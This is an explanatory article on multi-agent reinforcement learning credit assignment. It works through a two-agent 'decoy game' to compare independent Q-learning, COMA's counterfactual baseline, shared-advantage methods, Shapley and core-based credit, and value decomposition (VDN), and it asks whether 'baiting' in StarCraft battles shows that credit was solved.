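# Credit assignment in cooperative multi-agent learning, and whether self-sacrifice and coordination emerge from value-based training

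## Shared rewards, credit, and what sacrifice means for a team of learners

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to pursue a common goal. Each agent controls one part of the system, such as a car at a junction, a router in a network, or a soldier in a video game. Usually, the environment returns a single number after every step as a reward shared by the whole team. This reward does not show how much each agent's action contributed. Working that out is the multi-agent credit assignment problem, and researchers have proposed many training methods to ease it since about 2017.

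Some of those researchers report simulated battles in which one unit leaves its teammates, draws the enemy after it and dies, and the rest of the team wins. They call this baiting, or sacrifice, and take it as a sign that their method solved credit assignment, since an agent would be unlikely to learn to die for a reward it could not trace back to its own death. Whether this inference holds depends on what the learning rules compute and on what else in the experiments could have led to the same deaths.

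### Learning from reward

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026; MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning) describes single-agent reinforcement learning as roughly the following loop. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and gets back a new state and a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. Its policy maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions, such as an 80% chance of attacking and a 20% chance of retreating. A learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy, and the loop repeats over many episodes, each a complete game.

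The algorithm tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards from now to the end of the episode. Most algorithms discount it:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a win worth 10 that lies fifty steps ahead counts for about 6 now.

A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following some policy. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy needs no further plan, because it can take the action with the highest value each time. Q-learning estimates these values from experience. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the update after each step as

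$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where α is the learning rate and s′ the next state. The bracket measures how far the old estimate was off: the reward just received, plus the best value available afterwards, minus the old estimate. Suppose an action stands at 5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the game ends at once with a reward of 10. The new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × (10 − 5) = 5.5, and it creeps towards 10 if the good result keeps coming. In anything larger than a toy problem, a neural network replaces the table of values.

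An agent that always took its top-rated action would never find out that it had underrated another one, so it has to explore. In the common method, epsilon-greedy, the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes its top-rated action, with ε starting near 1 and shrinking during training. Actor-critic methods instead keep the policy in a separate network (the actor) and use a value estimate (the critic) only to judge which of the actor's choices did better than expected.

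### Many learners, one reward

The standard model of a cooperating team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent. All agents act at once, and their combination of actions is the joint action. The state and joint action determine the probability of each next state and the single reward that the whole team receives. Each agent gets only a partial observation of the state and must act on its history, the record of what it has observed and done so far. A solution is one policy per agent. The joint action value, Q, is the expected future team reward after the agents take a given joint action.

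If one program could see everything and control every unit, the team would amount to a single agent with a very long list of actions. That list grows exponentially with the number of units (six units with 29 actions each have about 595 million joint actions), and in many applications the units cannot consult a common controller. Independent Q-learning instead has each agent learn its own action values, using the update above with the shared reward and treating its teammates as part of the environment.

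Amato shows that an agent that treats its task as a single-agent problem learns a value for each action that averages over whatever its teammates did when it took that action in training. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) specifies when this treatment is valid. The agent does face an ordinary single-agent problem if its partners are frozen, but not once they learn too, as they do in nearly every training run, because the same action in the same situation then starts to yield different rewards.

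Most current methods sit between these extremes. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm can use the full state and all agents' actions during training, usually in a simulator, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced a well-known example, COMA, which uses a centralised critic to estimate what one agent's action was worth to the team.

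### Which move, and which agent

Credit assignment is also a problem for a single agent. A chess program that receives +1 at the end of a won game has no direct way to tell which of its forty moves led to the win. Working out which earlier actions led to a later reward is called temporal credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the idea to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". The survey treats the question of which agents were responsible as a separate problem and does not cover it.

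Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this separate issue with two agents that gather resources on a grid and share a reward of +1 for each one collected. Agent A sees a resource but walks away from it just as agent B picks up another. The team reward is +1, so A's learning rule reinforces walking away. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) links the same difficulty to the "lazy agent" problem, in which some agents contribute little while others earn the reward for the whole team.

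Designers can sometimes give each agent its own reward, but often only the team total exists. Individual rewards can always be summed into a team reward, but *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) points out that they cannot be recovered from the total.

The problem also arises outside video games. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) list it among the obstacles to training language models as teams. They trained organisations of up to nine agents on one collective reward, with no estimate of any agent's contribution. The organisations' average over 16 held-out benchmarks still rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, though the method needed very large training batches. A team can therefore learn to cooperate without an explicit solution to the credit problem, so cooperation alone is weak evidence that a method has solved it.

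A unit that dies early as bait raises both credit questions, because its decisive move came long before the win and several other units acted in the meantime.

### The decoy game

The decoy game is an example small enough to solve by hand. Two agents face an enemy, and each simultaneously makes a single choice, Fight or Lure. If both fight, they do modest damage and the team gets 4. If exactly one lures, that agent draws the enemy away and dies, its partner destroys the distracted enemy, and the team gets 10. If both lure, nobody attacks and the team gets 0.

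| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team reward | Agent 1's own damage | Agent 2's own damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | Fight | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Fight | Lure | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lure | Fight | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lure | Lure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the designer rewards each agent only for its own damage. If its partner fights, an agent gets 2 for Fight and 0 for Lure. If its partner lures, it gets 10 for Fight and 0 for Lure. Fight is better in both cases (game theorists say that it dominates), so two competent learners both fight, the team collects 4, and neither agent sacrifices itself. This scheme does assign credit in a literal sense, since the two damage figures add up to the team reward in every case. But it creates the wrong incentive, because everything the lurer contributes is credited to its partner.

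When Foerster and colleagues presented COMA in 2017, they wrote that hand-designed individual rewards "often fail to encourage individual agents to sacrifice for the greater good".

Now pay both agents the team reward. An agent whose partner fights gets 4 for fighting and 10 for luring, so luring is the better action by the lurer's own reward. Dying costs it nothing that the reward counts. (This assumes that the training rule still credits an agent with what the team earns after its death, which holds trivially in a one-step game and is far from automatic in a longer one.)

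For this reason, sacrifice under a shared reward is not altruism. An altruist bears a cost so that somebody else can gain, but the lurer here receives 10, the same as the survivor, and has no private interest to give up. A closer comparison is a chess player who gives up a rook to force mate. We need to explain how an agent finds such a move, not why it would be willing to make it.

*Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) separates cooperation from self-sacrifice in a modified prisoner's dilemma. One of the two players has an extra action, Sacrifice, which gives that player 0 and the other 21. Mutual cooperation gives each player 10, so sacrificing adds only one point to the joint total. Both players learned by tabular Q-learning from a weighted mix of their own payoff and the sum of both payoffs, with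 the weight on the sum varied in steps of 0.1. Both defected at weights of 0.3 or less and cooperated from 0.4 to 0.8. The player who could sacrifice did so only at 0.9 and above.

These runs used the same learning rule and differed only in the reward. One player learned to give up everything without any special credit method. The game does make this easy to learn, though. Sacrifice earns the pair 21 whatever the partner does, so a learner can judge it without knowing anything about the partner. Luring helps only if the partner fights.

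### What independent learners make of it

Put two independent Q-learners into the decoy game with the shared reward. Early in training both act at random, so each one's partner fights half the time and lures half the time. The averages come out as

$$\text{Fight: } \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 = 7 \qquad \text{Lure: } \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = 5$$

Both agents rate Fight higher, so both choose it, and the team gets 4 when it could have gotten 10. Each agent's estimate is correct for the randomly acting partner it trained with, but the partner no longer acts randomly once the two stop exploring.

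How long the pair stays at 4 depends on whether the agents keep exploring. Let p be the probability that the partner lures. Fight then averages 4 + 6p and Lure averages 10 − 10p, so Lure is the better reply when p is below 3/8. Once exploration has faded enough that each agent lures less often than that, an agent's estimate for Lure will rise if it keeps trying Lure and updating. Agents that settle based on their early data, or explore too little afterwards, stay at 4. Agents that keep sampling eventually leave it, but both get the evidence for luring at about the same time, and if both switch, the team gets 0. To avoid this, some accident of exploration has to make one agent switch before the other.

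Garrido-Merchán describes the general form of this problem. Treating a shared-reward game as a single decision problem over joint actions gives the right optimal value, but it loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions the separate agents will pick. The decoy game has two optimal joint actions, since either agent may be the lurer. Optimism alone does not solve the problem either. Amato discusses distributed Q-learning, in which each agent remembers the best result each action has ever given and ignores the average. In the decoy game, Fight and Lure have both given 10 at some point, so the agents face a tie, and the method works only because each agent also stores the action that first reached the best result.

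Harsher payoffs can make the trap permanent. In the climbing game, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier proposed in 1998, two agents earn 11 for the best joint action, but −30 if one plays its part and the other picks a particular wrong action. With the payoffs listed in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), one agent's part in the best joint action averages about −6.3 against a random partner, while a safe action that can never earn more than 6 averages about 3.7. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also concludes that independent learners rarely reach the optimum because each agent's part in it has a low expected return unless the partner is already playing its own. Preferring a safe action for this reason is called relative overgeneralisation, and it occurs in a milder form in the decoy game.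 The climbing game also has a joint action worth 7 from which either agent loses by changing its action alone, so more patience does not help.

### StarCraft battles as a test

The reports of baiting come from a much more complex game, the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark, SMAC, made up of fourteen small battles in that game, without its economy or construction of buildings. Each unit on the learning side is a separate agent. The game's scripted program, which doesn't learn, controls the enemy units and sends them to attack. An agent observes only what is within a radius of nine and can attack only within a radius of six, though the training algorithm may use the full state of the map. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, attack a particular enemy in range, or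 stop. The designers also turned off the units' automatic return fire, so agents have to learn to hit back.

Because units can only see so far, a teammate that is out of sight looks exactly like one that has died. When a bait runs off across the map, the units it leaves behind cannot tell from their observations whether it is still alive.

A battle ends when one army is destroyed or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The score is the win rate. In the designers' protocol, training pauses every 10,000 steps for 32 test battles without exploration, and each experiment consists of five independent training runs because results vary with the random seed. The agents learn from a separate reward, which by default counts damage and kills as well as wins.

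Two maps matter most for baiting. On "corridor", the learners control six Zealots, sturdy units that fight at close quarters, against 24 Zerglings, which are small, fast and individually weak. On "3s5z_vs_3s6z", they control three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots against three Stalkers and six Zealots. Samvelyan and colleagues classed both maps as "Super Hard". Only QMIX, which builds the team's value from one value per agent, made real progress on any of the five maps in that class, and it did so on only two. The designers suspected that exploration was the bottleneck.

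The designers also had a solution in mind for corridor. The Zealots were to stand together and wall off the narrow part of the map so that the Zerglings could not attack from all sides. A team that wins by sending one Zealot away to die as bait has found a strategy the designers did not describe, which partly explains why people find the videos impressive.

The videos don't show why a trained team learned to bait, because the battle would look the same whatever the cause. A credit method may have estimated how much the bait's death helped the team. But a shared reward already makes luring the most rewarded action, and in the decoy game ordinary independent learners can learn it if they explore long enough and one of them happens to move first. Rewards for damage and kills could also have reinforced the right steps along the way, or the baiting run could be the one lucky run in five or the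 result of careful tuning.

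## Centralised critics and counterfactual credit

One way to measure an agent's contribution is to compare what the team received with what it would have received if that agent had acted differently. The team never receives the second amount, so the algorithm has to estimate it, and its designer has to decide what counts as acting differently. Most explicit credit methods differ in how they handle these two problems.

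### Difference rewards

Foerster and colleagues trace the idea to the difference rewards that David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described in 2002. Agent *a* learns from

$$D^a = r(s,\mathbf{u}) - r(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},c^a))$$

where s is the state, **u** is the joint action, **u**⁻ᵃ stands for the actions of everyone except *a*, and cᵃ is a default action chosen by the designer. The agent's reward is the team reward minus what the team would have received had *a* taken the default while everyone else did exactly the same.

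In the decoy game, rewarding each agent for its own damage made fighting the better choice even when luring would have helped the team. A difference reward cannot create that conflict because its second term does not depend on what *a* does, so any change in *a*'s action that raises Dᵃ raises the team reward by the same amount. If the partner fights, switching from Fight to Lure raises the team reward from 4 to 10 and the difference reward by 6, whichever default the designer picked.

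The size of the credit depends on the default action. Suppose agent 1 lures, agent 2 fights, and the team gets 10. If the default is Lure, replacing the fighter's action leaves two lurers, who earn 0, so the fighter's difference reward is 10. If the default is Fight, the replacement changes nothing, and the fighter gets 0. The lurer gets 0 with default Lure and 6 with default Fight. Either default works for training, since both rank each agent's actions correctly. But someone who uses these numbers to judge which agent won the battle will reach opposite conclusions under the two defaults. In a real task there may be no neutral action to use as the default, since a soldier who stands still can block a path or draw fire.

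The other difficulty is finding the reward for a joint action that the agents did not take. A simulator that can return to an earlier state can replay the step once per agent, but this requires many extra simulations. Foerster and colleagues point out that StarCraft does not allow such replays. Some earlier researchers trained a model to predict the missing reward, but they still needed a default action.

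### How COMA computes credit

COMA replaces the simulator with a learned critic, and the default action with the agent's own policy. The critic is centralised in that it uses the full state and the joint action. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, knows of no formal definition of centralised training and uses the term for training with any information that agents will lack when they act.

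In an actor-critic method, each update makes the action just taken more likely if a signal is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the signal's size. A simple centralised critic estimates the state value V(s), the expected return from state s, and gives every agent the same signal, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measures how much better the step went than expected. If agent 2's bad exploratory move makes the signal negative, the update also makes agent 1's good move less likely. This noise increases as more agents explore.

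COMA's critic instead estimates the joint action value Q(s,**u**), and agent *a* learns from the counterfactual advantage

$$A^a = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - b^a, \qquad b^a = \sum_{x} Q(s,(x,\mathbf{u}^{-a}))\,\pi^a(x|\tau^a)$$

The sum bᵃ is the counterfactual baseline. It covers every action x that agent *a* could have taken, with the teammates' actions held fixed, and weights the value of each by πᵃ, the probability that *a*'s policy assigns to x after the history τᵃ. So the agent gets credit for doing better than it does on average in that situation.

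In the decoy game, Q is the payoff because the game ends after one step. Suppose each agent chooses Fight or Lure with equal probability, and agent 1 lures while agent 2 fights. With agent 2's action fixed, fighting is worth 4 to agent 1 and luring is worth 10, an average of 7, so agent 1's advantage is 10 − 7 = +3. With agent 1's action fixed, fighting is worth 10 to agent 2 and luring is worth 0, an average of 5, so agent 2's advantage is 10 − 5 = +5. A plain state-value baseline would be 6, the average of all four payoffs, and would give both agents an advantage of +4.

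The bait therefore receives less credit than the survivor, which is correct given the payoffs. If the bait had fought, the team would still have received 4, but if the survivor had lured instead of fighting, the team would have received nothing.

A network with one output for each joint action would be impractically large. COMA's network instead takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs a value for each of agent *a*'s own actions. The formula uses only these values, so one pass through the network per agent is enough.

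Subtracting the baseline does not change where learning leads on average. Its expected contribution to agent *a*'s update, for given teammates' actions, is

$$\sum_{u^a}\pi^a(u^a|\tau^a)\,\nabla\log\pi^a(u^a|\tau^a)\,b = b\sum_{u^a}\nabla\pi^a(u^a|\tau^a) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so the probabilities cancel. The baseline b does not depend on *a*'s own action, so it moves outside the sum. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero and the baseline term vanishes. This leaves the ordinary policy gradient for the whole team treated as a single agent. Foerster and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, following this gradient converges to a local maximum of the team's return.

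Counterfactual credit can leave agents at a poor local maximum. In the climbing game, it gives neither agent a reason to leave the joint action worth 7.

### Less noise, same objective

The decoy game illustrates the proof numerically. Each agent has one parameter, its preference for Lure (the log-odds of luring), set to zero so that both actions are equally likely. The update adds half the signal to this preference after a lure and subtracts half after a fight. The table lists agent 1's signal in each of the four outcomes, then the mean and variance of the resulting change in its preference.

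| Signal for agent 1 | Both fight | Only 2 lures | Only 1 lures | Both lure | Average change | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 | 13.25 |
| Difference reward, default Fight | 0 | 0 | 6 | −10 | −0.5 | 8.25 |
| Difference reward, default Lure | −6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 8.25 |
| Team reward minus state value | −2 | +4 | +4 | −6 | −0.5 | 4.25 |
| COMA's counterfactual advantage | −3 | +5 | +3 | −5 | −0.5 | 4 |
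| Agent 1's own action value minus state value | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Every signal moves agent 1 away from luring by the same amount on average, so COMA suffers from the same relative overgeneralisation as independent Q-learning. If the agents followed the average exactly, each would settle on luring with probability 3/8 and the team would average 6.25. The team can still reach 10 only through chance exploration.

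Counterfactual credit can help a team keep a good sacrifice once it has found one, but the team still has to find it by exploring. Once both agents almost always fight, the baseline is about 4, the advantage of fighting is about 0, and training stalls. The critic may already value a lone lure at 10, but COMA only updates the probability of the action an agent actually took. When an agent does try luring, its advantage is about 10 − 4 = +6, which strongly and correctly reinforces luring.

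### What COMA's StarCraft experiment measured

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in the original StarCraft, two years before SMAC, on four battles between equal armies. They limited each unit's view to its firing range and trained on a shared reward that counted damage and kills as well as wins. Each method had 35 independent training runs per map. The comparison with central-QV isolates the effect of the counterfactual baseline, because central-QV also learns a central Q but subtracts the state value instead.

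| Units per side | Hand-coded rule | Best independent actor-critic | Best central critic without counterfactual baseline | COMA, mean | COMA, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35% | 56% | 83% | 87% | 98% |
| 5 marines | 66% | 63% | 71% | 81% | 95% |
| 5 wraiths | 70% | 57% | 76% | 82% | 98% |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63% | 27% | 39% | 47% | 65% |

COMA had the highest mean of any learned method on all four maps. It led the best central critic without the counterfactual baseline by 4, 10, 6 and 8 points, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap on every map except the wraith map. On three maps, centralising the critic contributed more of the improvement over independent learning than the counterfactual baseline did. The exception is the five-marine map, on which the researchers also tuned the hyperparameters (settings such as learning rates).

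On the mixed map, COMA's mean of 47% was well below the 63% from a hand-coded rule that runs forward and concentrates fire on one enemy at a time, and even the best COMA run barely passed 63%. Foerster and colleagues also tried critics built to handle larger teams, and found that the bottleneck was the difficulty of multi-agent exploration, not the centralised critic. That fits the decoy game, where accurate credit helps little until an agent tries the lure.

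### Shared signals and implicit credit

Some of the most widely used methods don't explicitly assign credit to individual agents. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) is an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. *Multiagent Model-based Credit Assignment for Continuous Control* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual multi-agent version, which most researchers call MAPPO. A central critic estimates the state value, and every agent learns from the same advantage, so in the decoy game a successful lure gives both agents +4. In independent PPO, each agent's critic uses only that agent's observations.

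In 2020, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that, on SMAC, independent PPO could match or beat methods that learn a joint value. Chao Yu and colleagues reported in 2021 that MAPPO was competitive with leading value-based methods on the same benchmark. These results cast doubt on the inference that a method with a strong SMAC score must have worked out each agent's contribution.

Shared signals can work because the noise averages out. Over many samples, the team's advantage varies systematically with an agent's action only because of that action's effect, and the table's average of −0.5 is the same with or without individual credit. Averaging out the noise takes more samples, though, and Zarov and colleagues needed very large batches. Han and colleagues call the shared advantage decent but often inefficient, because a robot joint that barely affects the motion gets the same signal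 as the others.

The last row of the table shows a critic that takes only agent 1's action as input. It values Fight at 7 and Lure at 5, and it produces the correct average with no variance because it has already averaged over the partner's actions. Xueguang Lyu and colleagues proved the general version in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. When both are accurate, centralised and decentralised critics give the same expected policy gradient, and the centralised critic's gradient has equal or higher variance.

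The condition "once accurate" matters because the decentralised critic's 7 and 5 go out of date when the partner changes its policy, and they bias the updates until the critic relearns them. A centralised critic for the decoy game has nothing to relearn, since the payoff of each joint action stays the same, but the teammates' sampled actions add variance to the updates. Lyu and colleagues also warn that a critic given the true state can bias learning when agents observe only part of it. The critic may distinguish two situations that look identical to the agent, while the agent needs a value based on the information available to it, including the value of gathering more.

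Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that explicit credit assignment may be unnecessary. Their method, LICA, instead needs a centralised critic whose gradient carries enough information for each agent, and exploration that continues throughout training.

LICA's critic takes every agent's action probabilities as inputs and outputs an estimate of the team's value. A second network reads the state and sets the critic's weights, so the state directly shapes the gradient that each agent receives. Training then changes each policy in whatever direction raises the critic's output. In the decoy game, if the agents lure with probabilities p and q, an exact critic would compute

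$$Q(p,q) = 4 + 6p + 6q - 16pq$$

The slope with respect to p is 6 − 16q, which is −2 when the partner lures half the time. This slope is specific to agent 1 without a baseline. Because it is negative, LICA has the same initial bias towards fighting as everything in the table.

Zhou and colleagues built a one-step traffic game to show that explicit credit has limits. Two cars at a junction each pass or wait, and the team earns 1 if exactly one passes and 0 otherwise. They argue that COMA's average advantage in this game is zero, so it would do no better than chance with a perfect critic. They add that imperfect critics and random sampling let it learn in practice. Across 20,000 random initialisations of 60 steps each, LICA quickly settled on one of the two solutions.

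The zero average comes more from the game than from COMA. When both cars pass half the time, each action succeeds half the time, so any method that follows the true gradient starts with an expected update of zero. A learner has to break this tie. LICA's faster convergence shows that it breaks the tie efficiently, but this is only weak evidence that counterfactual credit itself is the problem.

Zhou and colleagues replaced LICA's critic with an ordinary network on one SMAC map, and performance dropped sharply. They also found that a new exploration bonus, which grows as a policy becomes more certain, sped up learning. They treat sustained exploration as a condition for the method to work, so LICA's wins cannot be attributed to better credit assignment alone. They also raise an ethical concern about the objective, which is that maximising a shared reward may require "sacrificing certain agents",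 but they do not suggest that sacrifice would be a sign of good credit assignment.

### Dividing the team's advantage

COMA's credits of +3 and +5 add up to 8, although the team did only 4 better than its average of 6. The formula evaluates each agent's action while holding the other's fixed, so both agents get credit for how well their actions fit together. This double counting is acceptable in a training rule, but it makes the credits a poor way to divide up a result. Other methods require the credits to add up to the team's advantage.

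The simplest is sequential. Put the agents in some order and reveal their actions one at a time. Each agent's credit is the change in expected value when its action becomes known:

$$A^{i_m} = Q^{i_{1:m}} - Q^{i_{1:m-1}}$$

Here the superscript on Q lists the agents whose actions are known, and Q averages over the policies of the rest. The sum telescopes, so the credits always add up to the team's advantage. Researchers call this the multi-agent advantage decomposition.

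The credit depends on the order in which the actions are revealed, though. In the successful lure, with both policies even, revealing the lure first lowers the expected value from 6 to 5, so the lurer gets −1. Revealing the partner's attack then raises it to 10, so the fighter gets +5. In the opposite order, the fighter gets +1 and the lurer gets +3.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, removes this dependence by averaging over all orders. Here it gives the lurer (−1 + 3)/2 = +1 and the fighter (5 + 1)/2 = +3. Han and colleagues write it as a weighted average of what agent i adds to each coalition C, meaning each subset of the other agents:

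$$\psi^i = \sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|N|-|C|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where N is the set of agents and v(C) is the value of a coalition. The related Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, which makes no difference with two agents.

To define v(C), Han and colleagues let the coalition's members take their actual actions and give everyone else a default action, so the credits again depend on the choice of default. With default Fight, the Shapley credits for the successful lure are 6 for the lurer and 0 for the fighter, while with default Lure they are 0 and 10. Averaging over orders makes the division fair relative to the default, but the designer still has to choose that default.

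Han and colleagues applied counterfactual credit to simulated robots, with each joint as a separate agent. An ordinary critic gave inaccurate values for combinations of joint movements that the robot had rarely tried, so they trained a model of the robot's dynamics and rewards to estimate those values. They report higher rewards and faster learning than with a shared advantage or with credit computed without the model.

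*Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different solution from game theory, the core. A division of credit is in the core if every coalition receives at least what it is worth on its own. The paper's method, CORA, defines a coalition's worth as the advantage the team would expect if the coalition's members took their sampled actions and the other agents followed their current policies, so it needs no default action. Often no division meets the core's condition for every coalition, so CORA lets each coalition's share fall short by up to ε and looks for the smallest ε that makes a division possible, while also preferring even shares.

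In CORA's motivating example, two agents both try a new action, and the team advantage is −5. Agent 1's action would have been worth +5 if agent 2 had behaved as usual, while agent 2's would have been worth −5 if agent 1 had behaved as usual. MAPPO would give both agents −5, discouraging agent 1's good action as well as agent 2's bad one. CORA's constraints would allow, for example, +2.5 for agent 1 and −7.5 for agent 2.

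CORA does not help with the decoy game's opening problem. When both policies are even, the coalition constraints allow an equal split in all four outcomes, so each agent gets half of the team's advantage (+2 each for a successful lure). A lone lurer has a coalition value of −1 when its partner acts at random, so there is no promising individual action whose credit the core could protect.

Ji and colleagues typically sampled about half of the 2ⁿ possible coalitions of n agents. They also used the lower of two critics' estimates, since critics tend to overrate untried combinations. On five SMAC maps, with eight seeds each, CORA learned faster and won more often than MAPPO and a variant that updates agents one after another. The maps did not include corridor or 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the two that matter for baiting. In another test, two agents must pass each other in a narrow corridor, and one has to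 give way. CORA did well there, but the agent that yields still reaches its goal afterwards, so yielding falls far short of self-sacrifice.

### Credit in teams of robots and language models

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning* (Xu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to teams of robots run by much larger models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. If one arm drops its side of a pot, training on the whole failed attempt would also make the other arm less likely to hold on. The method therefore computes sequential advantages from recorded attempts and trains each robot only on the steps where its own advantage is positive.

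Average success across eight simulated tasks rose by 8.1 percentage points after this stage. That gain also includes the effect of new data collection, with human demonstrations for starting positions where the robots always failed. On four harder tasks, average success rose from 42.8% to 50.3% without those demonstrations and to 56.0% with them. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the credit filter, because Xu and colleagues did not report a version that filtered whole team attempts by the team's advantage. They also fixed the order of the agents arbitrarily, and in the decoy game that order would decide whether the filter keeps the lure (+3) or discards it (−1).

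Language models allow credit to be written as text. In *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026), each agent's policy is a written prompt. A central language model reads the record of a complete episode and writes how each agent's actions helped or hurt the outcome. Other model calls turn these comments into suggested edits, merge them across episodes, and rewrite the prompts.

After five rounds, LangMARL had the best average score on every benchmark tested, though some margins were small. On a multi-step question-answering test it scored 60.2%, against 59.1% for Reflexion, a method in which agents reflect on their failures. In a game where 20 pistons must push a ball together, its reward was 22.9, against 14.3 for the best alternative. Replacing individual credit with shared feedback made learning slower and less stable. This is better evidence that individual credit helps than the benchmark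 scores are, because the rest of the system stayed the same. But Yao and colleagues did not check the written credits against known contributions, so detailed feedback might help even when it credits the wrong agent.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, tie credit to bidding. Three language-model agents (a logger, a miner and a smith) try to make an iron pickaxe in the game Minecraft. At each turn every agent bids between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder acts. After the episode, the algorithm passes rewards backwards through the turns:

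$$k_t = W_t - b_t W_t, \qquad W_t = e_t + b_{t+1}W_{t+1}$$

Here kₜ is the credit kept by the agent acting at turn t, Wₜ is the accumulated value, bₜ is the winning bid, and eₜ is the environment reward at that turn. If the smith bids 0.8 and receives a reward of 6, and no reward follows, it keeps 1.2 and passes 4.8 back to whoever acted before it. Only one agent acts at a time, so finding the responsible agent amounts to finding the responsible turn, which makes this largely temporal credit assignment.

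The agents learn to bid from a comparison similar to a difference reward. The algorithm restores the game to an earlier turn, lets the runner-up act instead, plays to the end, and trains the original bidder towards whichever bid led to the better result. This requires extra simulation, which was not possible in StarCraft.

Xu and colleagues also tested the credit signal directly by keeping the bidding but replacing the bids in the credit formula with random numbers. Mean reward reached about 31, compared with about 42 for the full method and 15 for agents that took turns in a fixed order. The learned credit therefore added about 11 points, and even with random credit the bidding team earned about twice the reward of the team with fixed turns.

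Testing whether better credit and better scores go together requires a task where each agent's contribution is known. In *Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) built one for teams whose members can be replaced partway through. Their critic splits the team's value into the effect of the agents' actions, the effect of the replacement, and the interaction between them, such as a move that helps only because a strong teammate has left. The agents get no credit or blame for the replacement itself, because they did not cause it.

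This method averaged a return of 341, against 319 for MAPPO. A version without the constraints that keep the three parts separate had the highest return, 374, but gave agents the least accurate credit around a teammate's replacement, with an error of 3.6 against 2.1 for the full method. It estimated the effects of actions and of replacements more accurately than the full method, but its error on the interaction was nearly double, at 3.1 against 1.6.

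## Splitting a team value into one value per agent

COMA learns the value of joint actions and then uses a formula to calculate each agent's share. Value factorisation instead builds the joint action value from one learned value per agent and trains the combination on the shared reward. Gradient descent, rather than a formula, determines the split between agents, so researchers call this implicit credit assignment.

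### Adding the agents' values

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, used the simplest combination, a sum:

$$Q_{tot} = Q_1(\tau_1,u_1) + Q_2(\tau_2,u_2) + \dots + Q_n(\tau_n,u_n)$$

Here τᵢ is agent i's history and uᵢ its action, and a neural network that reads only agent i's own observations produces Qᵢ. The method, known as VDN, uses the team reward to train only the sum of the Qᵢ. As in ordinary Q-learning, the target y is the reward just received plus the discounted best value available afterwards, and training reduces the squared difference between y and the sum.

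Suppose that in one step of the decoy game, agent 1 lures, agent 2 fights, and the team gets 10. If agent 1's value for Lure is 2 and agent 2's value for Fight is 4, the sum predicts 6, so the error is 4. The derivative of a sum with respect to any of its terms is 1, so both agents receive the full error of 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, Lure rises to 2.4, Fight rises to 4.4, and the prediction becomes 6.8. In a larger problem, the same error is backpropagated through each agent's network to update its weights.

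Independent Q-learners would have had errors of 8 and 6 here, because each would have tried to predict all 10 points alone. In VDN, an agent learns only from the part of the reward that its teammates' values do not already account for. In the earlier example of two gatherers, one walks away from a resource while the other picks one up. Once the second agent's value predicts the +1, the sum is correct and the error is zero, so the first agent is not encouraged to walk away.

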